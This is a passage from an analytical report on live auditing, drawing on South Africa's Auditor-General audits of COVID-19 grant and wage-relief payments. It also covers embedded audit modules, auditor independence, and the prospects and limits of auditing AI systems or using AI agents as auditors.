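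By 14 July they had found 32,642 people who appeared to have other income or a government job. Paying them cost R11.42 million a month. SASSA had made about four million payments by then, so the flagged group was roughly 0.8% of the total.

The number of flagged people reached 67,770 by the end of August. The audit office put this at 0.32% of approved applications, but that calculation counts approved people once for each month they were approved. The flagged people amounted to about 1.1% of the 5.98 million people approved for August. SASSA still had to investigate these matches, and the auditors sometimes called the people ineligible and sometimes only potentially ineligible.

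The Unemployment Insurance Fund ran a larger scheme, which replaced part of the wages of employees whose workplaces had closed. Its new software treated every business as closed for 35 days in the first lockdown, even if the employer had reported a shorter closure. It also ignored wages that employers were still paying. Faults like these resemble a bad model update, because one mistake affects every claim of the same type.

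The auditors also found R140.6 million in wage payments to 35,043 people who were receiving money from other state bodies. Some payments went to people listed as dead or in prison. When the auditors compared payments with the amounts due, they found R84.2 million in overpayments and R250.9 million in underpayments.

### What stopped and what came back

SASSA suspended payments to the people the auditors had flagged until they could prove they were entitled to the grant. It also cancelled a tender for food parcels, partly because the auditors had found high administration costs and a risk of fraud.

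The wage fund had recovered about R3.4 billion by October 2020, around 8% of what it had paid out. The audit does not explain all of these recoveries. According to the fund's monthly figures, R159 million came back in May, before most of the fieldwork began, and a quarter of the total had come back by the end of July. Another R2.5 billion came back in August and September. By then the auditors had given the fund their findings, which may have sped up the recoveries, but the fund had also been paying claims for longer and had more mistakes to correct.

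The second round of tests provides better evidence of the audit's effect. The fund had added automatic checks in response to the first round, and the auditors examined payments made before and after each check started.

| Group that should have been blocked or checked | Check started | Claims paid before, from 10 July | Claims paid after, to 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children under 15 | 21 August | 30 | 0 |
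| People listed as dead | 21 August | 15,054 | 87 |
| Prisoners | 18 September | 18 | 11 |
| Government employees | 21 September | 9,246 | 1,253 |
| Soldiers | 21 September | 392 | 113 |

The last three rows make the checks look more effective than they were, because the period before the checks was more than twice as long as the period after. Daily payments to government employees fell by about two thirds and those to soldiers by about a quarter. Daily payments to prisoners did not fall, although the numbers are tiny. The fund's list of prisoners ended on 15 September, so its check could not catch anyone jailed after that.

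Whether the check for dead claimants worked depends on when it began, which is disputed. Managers said it began on 21 September and that no payments to dead people followed. Their own record of software changes gave the date as 21 August, which would mean the check let 87 claims through. An auditor of an AI system would face the same problem if the agency couldn't say exactly when a new version went live.

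The South African auditors could show within about two months that some fixes had failed. Ordinary follow-up is rarely that fast. GAO was still waiting for agencies to carry out nine cloud-security recommendations three years after making them. Of the audited South African bodies that had promised action after the first report, 37% had kept every promise by the second report, and the rest had kept at least some.

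Even so, the audit came too late for most of the wage money. The fund had paid R37.1 billion by the end of July, about 85% of what it would pay by the end of September. The auditors had a better chance with the grant, because SASSA had spent only about 36% of its original budget by the end of July and the government later extended the payments to January 2021. Live auditing is most useful in programmes that keep paying, as most benefit systems do.

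Legislators moved more slowly than the auditors. The committee overseeing social development had not discussed the first report with SASSA when the second came out. The committee that oversees the audit office welcomed the second report on 19 February 2021, 72 days after its release (Parliament of South Africa, 2021). The audit office was still presenting both reports to the health committee that year, in slides titled *First & Second Special Report on the financial management of government's Covid-19* (Auditor-General of South Africa, 2021).

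### People the checks wrongly refused

SASSA was rejecting about a third of grant applications each month, often because its databases were out of date. Under what the auditors called a "conservative" approach, it refused an application if any record suggested the applicant had another income, and reconsidered only if the applicant objected.

Of the 2.95 million applications rejected as of August, SASSA later approved 0.92 million and paid those applicants the money they had missed. That is nearly 14 times the number of people the auditors had flagged as wrongly receiving the grant. Others may have been entitled to it but never objected to their rejection. As with Robodebt, the people least able to respond were the most likely to lose out.

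The auditors examined the rejections, and their first report had warned that old data could lead SASSA to refuse people who qualified. But SASSA also stopped payments based on the auditors' own matches. A match can be wrong if someone has just lost a job and the payroll file is a month old. If 10% of the 67,770 flags were wrong, nearly 6,800 people would have lost the grant until they could prove they qualified. A false match in a live audit can leave someone without money for food the following month, whereas in a yearly audit it is an error in a report that the agency can dispute.

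### The auditor's code inside the system

Accountants had worked out ways to audit running systems long before the pandemic. Groomer and Murthy (1989), in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications*, proposed the embedded audit module, code inside the audited system that copies selected transactions to the auditor.

A module for the R350 grant could work like this:

1. The auditor sets a condition, such as a payment to someone on a government payroll.
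2. The module compares each payment with that condition as SASSA's software processes it.
3. If they match, the module copies the payment's details, the time and the software version to a file that the auditor controls.
4. The payment goes ahead, and the auditor decides whether to investigate.

*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991) described a different design at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The system took figures from a large billing system's reports, compared them with expected values and alerted auditors to unusual differences. It did not change the billing software, but the auditors could see only what the reports contained.

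The South African auditors mostly obtained files of payments and ran their own tests on them, which is slower than using a module but easier to start in an emergency. The wage fund kept changing its rules and procedures, so the auditors had to keep revising their understanding of it. A module would have needed the same revisions. If programmers renamed a database field, the module might stop finding matches without anyone noticing, because an empty file would suggest there were no problems.

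The module's file also has to be outside the agency's control. The auditors found that outside contractors had unmonitored access to SASSA's grant system and could have deleted the records of their own activity. SASSA disputed the finding but confirmed that one contractor's developer could view the live system.

In an AI system, a module could copy the model's version, input and output. It could also copy every business-register search that an agent made without a business number, the mistake that led to Harbour Joinery's refusal in the earlier example. But matching a name to a payroll is much easier than deciding whether a summary of a medical visit left out something important. To check those summaries, the module would have to send a random sample to people who could grade them.

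Recent proposals for auditing AI borrow parts of this idea. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, want audit offices to examine AI from design to use and not only "after the fact". Developers could also use the auditors' framework as a guide when building a system. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a protocol for AI agents that grades audits by their independence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that agencies have internal AI audit units and that inspectors general check whether those units work properly. The agency would then do most of the daily checks, and the outside auditor would need live access only to test those checks.

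### Judging your own advice

An auditor who advises officials during a programme may later have to judge the results of that advice. If the advice was bad, the auditor has a reason to play down the damage or blame the way officials carried it out.

The grant's auditors had to report on the failure of a check similar to one they had encouraged. They had recommended that SASSA explore other public and private data to confirm that applicants qualified. In August 2020, SASSA began using bank records to assess people who had challenged a refusal. Only six of 24 banks took part, and the test could not distinguish income from gifts from relatives. The government suspended it on 28 September because it was unfair. It is unclear how much the auditors' recommendation influenced SASSA. They described the test's flaws plainly but did not discuss whether their recommendation had contributed to its use.

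Auditing standards address this by separating advice from management. Under the Mexico Declaration, adopted by the international organisation of audit offices in 2007, an audit office must not take part in managing the bodies it audits, or appear to. GAO's Yellow Book calls the danger a self-review threat, the risk that auditors will fail to judge their own earlier work properly. It treats advice given during an audit as routine, as long as the agency's managers make the decisions. But under its rules, external auditors who take over the ongoing monitoring of an agency's internal controls lose their independence, and no safeguard can restore it.

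By that standard, an embedded module can copy suspicious payments, because the auditor is only gathering evidence, but it can't block them, because the auditor would then be deciding who gets paid. SASSA's policy of stopping payments to everyone the auditors flagged came close to giving the auditors that power, although SASSA formally made the decision.

Several safeguards would help. Auditors can say what a control should achieve, such as preventing payments to dead people, and let officials design the control. They can put their advice in writing and publish it with the agency's reply, as the South African office did. Auditors who gave no advice can do the later tests, and another country's audit office can review the most sensitive tests. An agency should also investigate a flagged payment, and hear from the person affected, before stopping it.

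The South African reports are somewhat reassuring about the auditors' independence. The auditors urged the wage fund to add checks and later reported that several of them did not work. They also kept their finding about contractors' access after SASSA rejected it. Auditors who were too close to the agencies would probably have written a gentler second report. Still, criticising how an agency carried out a recommendation is easier than admitting that the recommendation was wrong.

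### Staff, cost and access

Live auditing needs specialists who are scarce in many audit offices. The South African teams combined financial auditors with experts in data, fraud, cybersecurity and health. They were also completing the annual audits of national and provincial government, so they did only limited work on five of the programmes for the second report. According to Corruption Watch's *Poor planning for Covid-19 relief funds left municipalities vulnerable to fraud*, the third report covered 43 municipalities and left the other 214 to the normal audit cycle.

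Checking suspicious payments often takes more work than finding them. At ten minutes each, checking the first 32,642 grant matches would take about 5,400 hours, or a month's work for 34 people. A module that produced new matches every day would need a permanent team to check them.

The auditors also depended on others for data. Offices closed because of infections, and some employers refused to let auditors in. IOL's *Remote audits now the new normal for Auditor-General's office* reported that repeated interruptions had slowed the work. The army, citing national security, would not let the wage fund compare its full list of claimants with military records, so the fund decided to risk paying soldiers and recover the money later. In a live audit of an AI system, a supplier could similarly withhold logs it regards as confidential.

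### Switzerland's AI agents for auditors

Some audit offices hope AI agents can do part of this work. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *A novel digital audit workforce* (2025) promised wider coverage and faster collection of evidence. *Building a future Digital audit workforce* (Schreyer and Willig, 2026) argued that agents suit audit work because they can handle realistic tasks that often have no single correct answer.

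Later in 2026, *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) drew on the Swiss office's early experience to argue that audit offices can no longer treat agents as a distant prospect. It cited an estimate by the four largest accounting firms that agents will contribute 20% to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029. These firms have a commercial interest in the technology, and their forecast covers agents' share of the work, not how much sooner audit reports will come out.

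Agents could speed up audits much less than they reduce the labour involved. In the US example, up to 74 days of the four-month reporting lag come after GAO sends out its draft, and agents would do little to shorten most of that time. If they cut the other 46 days or so by 30%, the report would come out two weeks earlier, and the mean detection delay for a yearly audit would fall from 10 months to about 9.5.

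Agents might help more with a live audit, where sorting matches is the main burden. If an agent could resolve nine tenths of the 32,642 grant matches, staff would have about 540 hours of checking left instead of 5,400. But its mistakes would affect people with very little money, so someone would have to recheck a sample of the cases it closed.

The agent would also be another system to audit. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) compared how 71 auditors worked with and without AI agents, in a design that reserved some tasks for people. In a second study, specialists in responsible AI said that before they could act on audit results, they needed to know what the audits had covered and whether others could reproduce them. They also regarded the auditing agents as systems that somebody has to maintain and evaluate.

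This matters most when auditors compare one period with another. The South African office could attribute most of the fall in payments to dead people to the fund's new check because the office's own test was a simple match against a death register. Suppose an AI agent had done the matching and its supplier had updated the model in September. The agent might then have flagged fewer claims because the fund had improved or because the new model missed more suspicious ones. To find out which, the office would have to retest the agent on cases with known answers, as an agency would with an AI judge.
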